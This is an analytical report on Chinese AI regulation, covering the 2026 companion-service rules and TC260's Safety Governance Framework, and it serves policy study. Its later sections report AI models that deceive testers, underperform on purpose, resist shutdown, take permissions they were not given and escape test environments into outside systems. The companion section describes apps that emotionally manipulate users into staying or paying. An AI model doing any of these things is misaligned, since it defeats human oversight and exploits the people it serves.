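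There is some evidence that enforcement affects which sources providers use. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign, in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages. This may have removed some unreliable text, but the CAC described the aim as making the data compliant and legal, and the quoted account gives no error rates before or after the change. In the same campaign, the companies 360 and DeepInsight improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content, which would increase refusals more than it would correct wrong answers.

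## Do Chinese rules also forbid manipulative conduct?

Chinese law also limits how some AI services may influence their users, even when their output contains nothing false. The main text is the 2026 companion rules on human-like AI services, which the CAC and four other government bodies issued on 10 April 2026. Since 15 July, providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions, or flatter them into a dependence that damages their real relationships. The rules apply only to services that behave like companions, so they don't cover an ordinary question-answering chatbot.

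### Which services do the rules cover?

The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Article 2 gives care, companionship and support as examples, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. The same article excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules probably don't apply to foreign providers because, unlike the 2023 Measures, they don't mention such providers.

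The December 2025 draft covered any emotional interaction with people, sustained or not. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, thought the burden would depend heavily on whether the rules covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final wording mostly limits them to companions, though a product's label does not determine whether it is covered. In Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* (2026), lawyers suggest checking whether a product has a stable character, continues a relationship between conversations, offers emotional support, and makes money from that relationship. On their reading, the rules could cover an app sold as a work assistant if it remembered employees' moods and kept up a relationship with them.

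### What would an official have to show?

Article 8 of the companion rules lists seven prohibitions. The first four concern kinds of content, such as rumours, defamation and encouragement of suicide. The fifth and sixth describe what a provider does to a user:

| Element | Flattery, Article 8(5) | Manipulation, Article 8(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The provider | The provider |
| Means | Excessive catering to the user | Emotional manipulation "or other means" |
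| Effect on the user | Emotional dependence or addiction | An unreasonable decision |
| Resulting harm | Damage to real relationships | Damage to lawful rights and interests |
| Purpose | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Either ban can apply even when no statement is false. "Please don't go" is neither true nor false, but it can still persuade a lonely person to stay. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI techniques likewise depends on how a system affects people's decisions.

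The lack of a purpose requirement matters because a model may learn to plead without anyone deciding that it should, if training rewards replies that keep users talking. Both bans use the verb 诱导 ("induce" or "lead on"), which suggests that the provider steers the user somewhere, so a provider could still argue that it never meant to steer anyone. But Article 10 deals with purpose separately. It forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction. Article 10 seems to cover these goals even if the provider fails to achieve them, leaving Article 8 to cover bad effects, probably including unintended ones.

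The ban on manipulation probably does require proof of harm. City-Yuwa and Latham & Watkins both translate the clause as including damage to users' lawful rights and interests, so a foolish decision without such damage would not be enough. Some summaries make the ban sound broader. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Huang Wenhong, of an industry research institute, describes it as covering emotional manipulation that leads to unreasonable decisions, and does not mention harm.

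Both bans protect users, and testers are not users in this sense, so neither ban covers the model that fails a test on purpose. The subjects that Article 23 lists for the safety assessment also do not specifically include deception of testers.

### What changed from the draft?

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), the draft for comment, named more methods of manipulation and did not require damage to the user's rights:

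| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" that lead to unreasonable decisions (7(6)) | Emotional manipulation or other means, with damage to users' rights (8(6)) |
| False promises | Banned if they seriously affect users' behaviour (7(4)) | No separate ban |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent (12) | No virtual partners or relatives; under 14, consent for other services (14) |
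| Older users | No imitation of their relatives (13) | Guidance and safety warnings (15) |
| Fines | None of its own (29) | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan in serious cases (30) |

The most important change for deception is that the final text drops "misleading information". Under the draft, an official could have acted against an app that used a misleading claim to talk users into a bad decision, even if the app had not played on their feelings. The final text may still cover this as "other means", but a provider could argue that the other means have to resemble emotional manipulation. Dropping "emotional traps" matters less, since the draft never defined the term.

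The penalties became heavier, whereas the CAC had removed the fine from the 2023 Measures before issuing them. If no other law provides a penalty, Article 30 lets the authorities issue a warning, order corrections and require the provider to stop registering new users. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can also stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A higher fine, up to 200,000 yuan, applies only if the breach endangered someone's life or health and harm followed. Even the maximum fine is small for a company the size of ByteDance, so an order to stop the service is the more serious threat.

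### Minors and reminders

Article 14 forbids offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other intimate relationships, and officials do not need to prove manipulation. Providers must also take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which guardians can block characters and limit spending.

Adults may have virtual partners, but Article 18 requires the provider to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI and not a person, in addition to meeting the general labelling rules. If the provider finds signs of excessive dependence, it must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

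These reminders can correct a user's false belief that they are talking to a person. They probably do less about attachment, because many users already know they are talking to an AI. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* describes Lin Jing, a 20-year-old student who spent several hundred yuan a month on a companion she knew was an AI. She told the paper that it was hard to find such a compatible lover in real life. She now sees pop-ups showing how long she has been chatting, and says they help her keep track of time.

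### An app that begs its user to stay

Suppose a woman tells her companion app to log out. The character says it will be lonely all night and begs her to stay. She stays, and it offers her a "closer relationship" for 98 yuan a month. She buys it.

The pleading alone probably breaches Article 19. A provider must end the service promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, and may not prolong the conversation to stop them leaving. An official would need only the chat log to establish the breach. The case would be weaker if she had only mentioned being tired.

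The sale is harder to challenge. Begging fits "emotional manipulation" well enough, but the official must also show that it led her to buy, that buying was unreasonable, and that it damaged her rights. Paying 98 yuan for something she enjoys may not meet the last two conditions. The case would be stronger if she had borrowed the money or if the upgrade added nothing. If she had refused the offer, there would be no purchase to challenge.

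The flattery clause would apply only after a longer history, perhaps months in which she cancelled dinners with friends to stay with the character. Article 10 might apply sooner. If the company had tested several pleas and kept the one that was best at getting users hooked, its records would be evidence of a forbidden goal, even if this user had left at once. The ban on false and harmful information in the 2023 Measures adds little, because nobody is likely to treat a fictional character's loneliness as a harmful falsehood.

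Some real apps have come close to this. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that its journalists tested several companion apps in April and May, and that some charged users to unlock intimate scenes. The Beijing News's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) describes a customer who bought an "AI girlfriend" membership that promised unlimited chat, then learned that unlimited chat required a more expensive tier. The draft's ban on false promises would have covered that complaint more directly than the final manipulation clause does, though ordinary consumer law may already cover it.

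### The older ban on addictive algorithms

The companion rules extend an approach that China already applied to feeds of posts and videos. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, forbid providers from setting up algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. A video app designed to keep someone scrolling late into the night could break that ban even if every video were accurate. The 2022 ban concerns how the algorithm works and does not mention damage to a particular user's rights. The companion rules also cover methods available to a talking character but not to a feed, such as flattery and appeals to affection.

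They also restore some of the protection against over-reliance for adults that the CAC had dropped from the draft of the 2023 Measures. The restored protection covers dependence on a virtual partner but not on a tool for drafting contracts.

### What did companies do in July 2026?

The companies behind the largest chatbots left this market before the rules could apply to them. Tencent closed Yuanbao's custom characters on 30 June, and in early July ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would do the same for Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. Users had been able to design a character, often a boyfriend or girlfriend, and talk to it over months. ByteDance described Doubao's change as a product adjustment and gave users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted them, according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026).

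Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the platforms had too many user-made characters to check one by one, so they closed off access to them to be safe. A tool could become a companion as it remembered more about its user. The rules were probably not the only reason. 聯合新聞網's *中國15日實施AI服務新規 豆包千問智慧體功能下架* cites an analysis that casual chats with characters used a lot of computing power and earned little. ByteDance stayed in the business by sending Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Maoxiang was one of the three services that the CAC had acted against in April over missing labels.

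Smaller apps had less choice. EchoMe left the app stores after local officials in Hangzhou pressed it to make changes, and had not returned by 21 July. Zhumengdao began requiring real-name checks for adults. MoMood suspended its whole service in May, and by mid-July its version for minors offered only English practice and help managing emotions. Another app added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after the rules took effect.

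The closures hurt some of the people the rules were meant to protect. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. The rules require providers to give notice before closing a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't give advance notice, but do not require them to help users cope with the loss.

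Enforcement since then has mostly concerned sexual content and age checks. On 20 July the CAC said a special campaign was targeting, among other things, AI software with unsuitable characters that produced suggestive or vulgar content. Officials can recognise such content from a screenshot, but to prove manipulation they must trace a user's decision back to what the character did. No fine under the companion rules appears to have been made public, so nobody outside the authorities knows how they will interpret the manipulation clause. Global Times reports that some minors have found ways round the age checks.

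### Are the terms too vague?

Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the uncertainty drove companies out. In National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), he asks how much feeling makes an interaction "emotional", since people understand the word differently, and says that firms would rather suspend a feature than risk a breach. Zhang similarly says that platforms have no measurable standard for "inducing addiction". Dong and Wang also criticise the definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026). They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and want decisions about who needs special protection to consider a user's mental state as well as age.

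The CAC's explanation focuses more on the dangers than on the definitions. According to The Beijing News, an official said that human-like services could help with childcare and companionship for older people, but also threatened minors' health, information security and users' lives. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The survey gives reason to worry about dependence, but it doesn't show that the services had manipulated anyone or help a provider tell warmth from "excessive" flattery.

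If the rules precisely listed forbidden techniques, a company could train its characters to use one that was not on the list. The rules are exact in places. They set ages, a two-hour interval, and a safety assessment for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But they lack guidance on ordinary cases between adults and their virtual partners, such as whether a character may say that it misses someone. The authorities could provide this guidance without fixing a threshold in advance by publishing decisions that explain which plea or sales offer went too far and why.

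## How does the Safety Governance Framework describe loss of control and deceptive models?

Version 3.0 of the Framework lists models that deceive their testers among the present risks of AI models, separately from hallucination. Version 1.0, two years earlier, warned only that future AI might try to seize control from humans. The Framework is only guidance, and the binding rules on false content and companion apps do not address models that deceive their testers.

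### From a future danger to reported behaviour

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under "ethical risks". The item covers AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to take control from humans. Its heading places these developments "in the future". The English version calls this "a risk", while The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, more cautiously describes it as something that could not be ruled out.

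Little else in version 1.0 dealt with this danger. Its technical measures for ethical risks were to prevent discrimination and give AI systems in key sectors emergency controls. Its list of risks did not include AI that deceives its testers, although about six months earlier TC260's own requirements for chatbots had warned of AI that might deceive humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, nonetheless credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment" of risks from the most advanced AI. That description fits the clauses on weapons and cyberattacks better than the single sentence on control.

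Version 2.0 added a warning, reported by The Straits Times, that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A sudden leap would be more dangerous than gradual progress because developers might have no time to notice the new abilities and respond. Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

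Sheehan and Singer note that a new appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. They cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered version 2.0's discussion of extreme risks one of its most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers loss of control in two places. The introduction to its list of risks still mentions a possible escape from human control, as one of the "derivative" risks, which come from AI's wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. But clause 2.1.1(d) lists conduct that could lead to such an escape among the "inherent" risks, meaning weaknesses in the technology itself.

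| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the danger arises | In the future | After a possible sudden leap in intelligence | Partly now, in conduct already reported |
| What the AI does | Acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power | Acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power | Breaks rules, takes permissions, deceives testers, refuses instructions |
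| Principle on control | None | Trusted application, preventing loss of control | The same principle, with agents named as a prominent risk |

The preface to version 3.0 also says AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which can then do the same. It calls for vigilance in case the technology develops faster than people can foresee or control, or in a direction they did not expect. Chinese experts had given similar warnings before. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports one from Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on AI that April.

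Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who called the Framework a yardstick for regulators, explained the change in the same television interview. He said that since late 2025 AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that an agent's actions online can now affect the physical world. An agent that can run programs and change files has many more chances to take permissions it was not given than a chatbot that only answers questions.

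### What does "loss of control" mean?

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, is broader than the English phrase usually is in AI safety debates. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two senses. In the first, a thing no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a wall but can still be switched off by its owner is out of control only in the first sense.

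The Framework uses "loss of control" for dangers of very different scale. Version 1.0 also used it for failures of AI in transport or medical diagnosis after improper use or an outside attack. Version 2.0 applied it to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a risk that concerns what people might learn from AI. In version 3.0, the term covers a single robot that malfunctions in a group. An official who promises to prevent loss of control may therefore be referring to a malfunctioning robot or to a system that humanity cannot stop.

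### The conduct in clause 2.1.1(d)

Clause 2.1.1(d) has the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期). It describes what a model might do to complete a task or reach a goal. Suppose a company uses an agent to book freight:

| Conduct in the clause | What the freight agent might do |
|---|---|
| Breaking rules | Book a carrier that the company has banned |
| Taking permissions or outside resources without authorisation | Give itself access to another department's budget |
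| Bypassing safety protections | Get round a limit on large payments |
| Actively deceiving evaluators | Tell a tester that it asked for approval when it did not |
| Hiding its real abilities | Do badly on purpose in a test of its hacking skills |
| Refusing a user's instructions | Continue booking after the manager tells it to stop |

The clause does not require the model to be self-aware or to want power. The freight agent could do everything in the table just to get the lowest price. The clause is easier to apply than the warning in version 1.0 because testers can observe whether an agent exceeded its permissions, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

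The word "actively" translates 主动, meaning that the model deceives on its own initiative. This separates clause 2.1.1(d) from 2.1.1(c), which covers attackers who use malicious instructions to get a model past its safeguards. Clause 2.1.1(c) applies if a criminal tricks the freight agent into paying a false invoice, while 2.1.1(d) applies if the agent hides an unauthorised payment from its testers without being prompted. Clause 2.1.1(b) suggests one reason a model might do this: its training may not have made it adopt the developer's safety rules well enough.

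The item on refusing instructions is the least precise. Providers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a bomb, and the national standard tests whether they do. These are also refusals of a user's instructions, but the clause's heading probably excludes them because the developer expected them. A refusal that the developer did not plan but would approve of, such as an agent declining to send money to an obvious fraudster, is harder to classify.

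The clause also mentions deception of evaluators, on whom everyone else relies to find out what a model can do. It doesn't mention deception of ordinary users, though an agent that lies to a customer about a delivery date might still be breaking rules to complete its task.

### Which incidents does the Framework describe?

A box below the clause lists three kinds of reported behaviour. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and interfered with the means of stopping them. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems. The Safety Governance Framework attributes the shutdown and underperformance cases to industry reports, and names no models or companies.

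The shutdown case closely resembles experiments published in 2025 by Palisade Research, an American safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes prevented its own shutdown. The deliberate underperformance resembles 2024 tests by Apollo Research, a British group. Its researchers let models discover that they would lose some of their abilities if they scored high in arithmetic, and some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then did worse on purpose. A low score would let a model keep those abilities, which is how it can be the more "favourable" result described in the box.

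The break-in is probably the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. That resembles the escape in the box, though the newspaper doesn't mention Kimi K3 entering anyone else's systems.

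Two weeks before version 3.0 came out, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned of the same combination. She called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report. Clause 2.2.3(c) of version 3.0 lists these attacks as a separate risk. It describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms an intention to attack by itself and then carries it out. Clause 2.1.1(d) doesn't mention intentions, so an official applying it would not have to decide whether a model can have them.

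The Hugging Face intrusion affected a real company, so it shows that agents can do this outside a laboratory. The shutdown and underperformance cases come from tests that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour, and the box does not give its frequency. A model that ignores a shutdown order might have prioritised its original task. That would still be a problem for someone trying to stop it, but it would not show self-preservation.

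Chinese models, too, increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that within a few months they went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Recognising a test is not itself deception, since the model may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. But a model can hardly behave better in tests than elsewhere if it cannot tell when it is being tested.

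### Why is hallucination a separate risk?

Hallucination has its own clause, 2.1.1(a), in the same list of model risks. Version 1.0 defined it as untruthful or unreasonable content that a model presents as fact. Version 3.0 describes it as output that does not match reality, is made up, or departs from the context the user gave. For example, a chatbot's summary of a contract departs from the context if it includes a penalty that is not in the contract, even if such penalties are common.

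Version 3.0 of the framework attributes these errors to the limits of the technology. A model learns from limited data and makes statistical judgements, which cannot be completely reliable. This explanation fits the duty of effort in the 2023 Measures and the Hangzhou court's view of what providers can foresee. A separate clause, under data risks, covers false personal information, such as Baidu's false claim that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison.

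If a model names the wrong chemicals in a safety test, an accuracy score can't show whether it guessed badly or hid what it knows. Letting the model look up documents might correct a bad guess, but it wouldn't stop a model from hiding what it knows.

The Framework acknowledges that the conduct described in clause 2.1.1(d) makes safety tests less reliable. This affects TC260's own standard, which has no check for a model that behaves well only during testing. Monitoring after launch may catch an ordinary chatbot's bad answers before they do much harm, but an agent's first bad action might do serious damage before monitoring catches it.

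### Does Beijing take loss of control seriously?

The Framework's growing detail is one reason to think that it does. An official who only wanted to reassure foreign governments could promise to keep AI under control, and would have little need to describe a model that underperforms in a test. Sheehan and Singer also think version 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The authorities released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and presented a different initiative at the United Nations the following week. Version 3.0 also appeared at that event, held this time in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

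In May 2026, the CAC, the state planner and the industry ministry issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and require users to keep the final decision. China is now drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

China's leaders have also spoken repeatedly about control. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that cannot safely accelerate on a motorway without working brakes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of humanity "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate.

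The most important statement came from Xi Jinping in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was the first time he had attended, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. He said AI should "always remain under human control" and called for better measures to prevent its loss. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his list of what was needed: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. (MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had a reason to choose encouraging ones.)

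Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 contains almost the same list, and also ends with AI always under human control. This suggests that TC260 adapted the principle to Xi's speech, which gives it more political weight. But technical experts and officials had already included preventing loss of control as a principle in version 2.0, ten months earlier, before Xi gave the idea such prominence.

### Is the language mainly diplomatic?

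Chinese officials also use the Framework to promote China's position abroad. The official notice of version 3.0 in Xinhua describes the earlier versions as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. China proposed this initiative in October 2023, calling for AI to be more controllable and for countries to respect one another's sovereignty. Version 3.0 recommends international cooperation through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. All three versions came with English translations.

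The day after the release, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the new version when asked about warnings from American AI researchers. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that he called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and argued that no country or company could solve the problem alone. He had criticised "fearmongering" the day before. The state newspaper Global Times went further, describing American calls to slow AI down as a "Cold War playbook" and arguing that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control.

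Some of the listed risks serve China's interests more directly. Version 3.0 counts export controls by "individual countries" as an inherent safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause, although version 1.0 had a very similar one. It also reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. It argues that, for China, AI risk means technology escaping the order of state and society, and that this risk includes American controls on technology.

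American sceptics also point to China's record in talks. Hart, an expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), says China used earlier meetings mainly to gather information about the United States and often sent diplomats who lacked technical knowledge of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

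These criticisms are better evidence about China as a negotiating partner than about whether it fears AI. A government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to let a rival inspect its companies. It can also use a sincere concern to win support abroad, so doing this does not show that the concern is fake.

### How high a priority is it?

The more serious doubt is whether loss of control is a priority. The Framework calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority", and Chinese policy documents often give loss of control little space. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the emergency guidance that TC260 issued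 in 2025 mentions the risks of the most advanced AI only briefly.

TC260's 90-page report on agents concentrates on nearer dangers such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds some concern about human control in the report's recommended measures, which include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The nearer dangers also overlap with clause 2.1.1(d), because preventing an agent from taking extra permissions makes it harder for the agent to escape control.

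The yearly updates may also let the CAC keep its influence over AI policy while it issues few new binding rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues. This could explain why a new version appears every September, but not why version 3.0 gives so much attention to models that deceive their testers.

Perhaps the fairest description comes from a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who thought in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the leaders had not yet decided what they thought about it. Xi's speech two months later suggests that it has risen further, though a speech and a guidance document commit the government to very little.

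China has moved more slowly on loss of control than on false content. In 2023 the CAC took about three months to turn a draft on generative AI into binding rules, while two years of warnings about loss of control have produced guidelines and a standard that is still in preparation. This is partly because chatbots were already producing banned content in 2023, whereas most of the incidents in the box are more recent. The mandatory standard for agents will be a better test of the government's intentions than further speeches, especially if it requires developers to check for the deception described in clause 2.1.1(d).

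## What does the Framework say about misuse, and what must developers do?

The Framework's advice on misuse goes well beyond developers' legal duties. It covers AI that helps terrorists, hackers and propagandists, and recommends limits on what AI systems can do without human approval. The legal duties still mostly concern services open to the public and the content they generate. No Chinese text appears to set a point at which a company must stop developing a model.

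### Where misuse fits among the risks

In version 3.0, TC260 sorts risks by source into inherent risks of the technology, application risks that arise when people use AI, and secondary or "derivative" risks to society. According to SESEC, version 1.0 had no class for secondary risks.

The Framework puts misuse mainly in the application class. TC260 uses three Chinese words for it: 误用 (using a tool wrongly), 滥用 (using it excessively or improperly) and 恶用 (using it maliciously). A nurse who relies on a chatbot for a dose it cannot calculate is using it wrongly, and a fraudster who has it write fake invoices is using it maliciously.

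The same false sentence can therefore fall into different classes, depending on its cause. A false recall notice for baby milk is an inherent risk if a chatbot hallucinates it, but misuse if a rival company asks the chatbot to write it. The 2023 Measures could ban both outputs as false and harmful information, but the remedies differ. Checking sources might prevent the hallucinated recall but would not stop the rival.

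TC260 does not always sort risks by whether a person misuses the AI. Its application risks include an agent that attacks outside systems on its own initiative, without anyone misusing it. It lists the removal of an open model's safeguards under inherent risks, although a person has to remove them.

Xi Jinping also distinguished inherent from secondary risks in his July 2026 speech. DigiChina's *Forum* treats this as a possible sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves, but says it is unclear whether China's leaders share the concerns of foreign safety researchers.

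### Weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda

Version 2.0 warns that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training includes knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. The Framework recommends keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

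That remedy is incomplete, because the warning concerns systems that look up documents before answering. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent could still find a paper on the subject and explain it. The provider would also have to control which documents the system can reach.

Version 3.0 describes cyberattackers who give AI instructions in ordinary language and no longer need much technical skill. They might also build AI weapons that attack without further direction. Defences that rely on fixed rules or samples of earlier attacks could fail, because AI can change its method during an attack. TC260 adds that countries' uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of power in cyberspace. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, made this point more directly in September 2026, when he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to Chinese infrastructure,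 according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

The Framework's treatment of propaganda mixes deception with political control. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 covers "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape how a population thinks), "information cocoons" (in which people see only what already suits them) and unlawful information that threatens the state's ideology. This last category depends on political content and could include true statements.

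Version 3.0 also discusses the poisoning of "generative engine optimisation", the practice of writing web pages so that chatbots will use them in their answers. Suppose a kettle maker plants fifty fake reviews on obscure websites, and a chatbot that searches the web then recommends the kettle. The chatbot has reported its sources faithfully, and the kettle may be good. The kettle maker is at fault for misleading shoppers, and a rule on conduct would address that more directly than a test of the chatbot's answer.

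### Open models without safeguards

An open-weight model is harder to protect from misuse because its developer loses control of the copies. Anyone with a copy can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer of a closed model can shut down a criminal's account or repair a fault for every user at once, but neither is possible when the model runs on the criminal's own computer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, adds that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it.

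Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these dangers. It warned that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and that a defect in one model could spread to products built on it. They were unsatisfied with the proposed remedy, which was stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

Version 3.0 is more specific. Clause 2.1.1(b) states that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot update every copy. It also states that closed models' safety rules are opaque, difficult for outsiders to audit and sometimes poor at judging context. Hugging Face ran into this last problem when it investigated the July break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so Hugging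 Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Version 3.0 also specifies prohibited acts and "red lines" for downloading and using open models, according to the presenter of a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Like the rest of the Framework, these red lines are only guidance.

Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, infers in Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* that officials have so far not considered the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He adds that open release has spread Chinese technology around the world and may improve foreigners' view of China.

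Version 3.0 also gives agents and robots their own sections among the application risks, and adds a nine-page appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews also reports new provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a technology under supervision. These include entry conditions for each industry and conditions under which a company may escape liability.

### How does the grading work?

TC260 recommends stricter safeguards for riskier systems. It grades risk mainly by the setting in which people use a system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. SESEC lists five grades from version 2.0: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also has five.

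| Factor | A shop's chatbot | An agent that operates a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Questions about deliveries and returns | Critical infrastructure |
| Level of intelligence | Answers, but cannot act | Plans and carries out switching |
| Scale | One shop's customers | Every home and hospital in a region |
| Likely grade | Low | Major or extremely serious |

The last row is an estimate because the three factors require judgement. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and each industry's regulators are supposed to adapt it. The shop's grade could rise if the chatbot could issue refunds and an online marketplace with 100 million customers adopted it, because a single fault could then cost a great deal of money.

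Lawyers writing on Mondaq suggest four grades for companies' own agents, based mainly on what each agent can access and do. An agent that only summarises internal documents is in the lowest grade. A customer service agent that handles order records is in the third, and one that makes payments or changes a working industrial system is in the fourth. The shop's chatbot can look up customers' addresses, so it might need more protection than its modest setting suggests.

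Grading by use works less well for deliberate misuse. Most people may use a general chatbot for homework and recipes, but that is a poor guide to how much it could help someone make a pathogen. The level of intelligence captures part of that danger, though a weaker model might have relevant knowledge that a very capable one lacks. Grading by use is also harder for the developer of an open model, who cannot know all the settings in which other people will use it.

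### Which safeguards does TC260 recommend?

OhmyNews compares version 3.0's advice on agents to the way a company manages its staff. Under this advice, a company gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any processes still running.

The agent on the power grid might read every meter but operate switches in only one district. An engineer would have to approve any action that could cut off a hospital. The operator would log the agent's actions and watch for warning signs, such as repeated attempts to reach systems outside its permissions. The Mondaq lawyers also recommend checking whether human approval works, because people who see hundreds of requests a day may start clicking "approve" without reading them.

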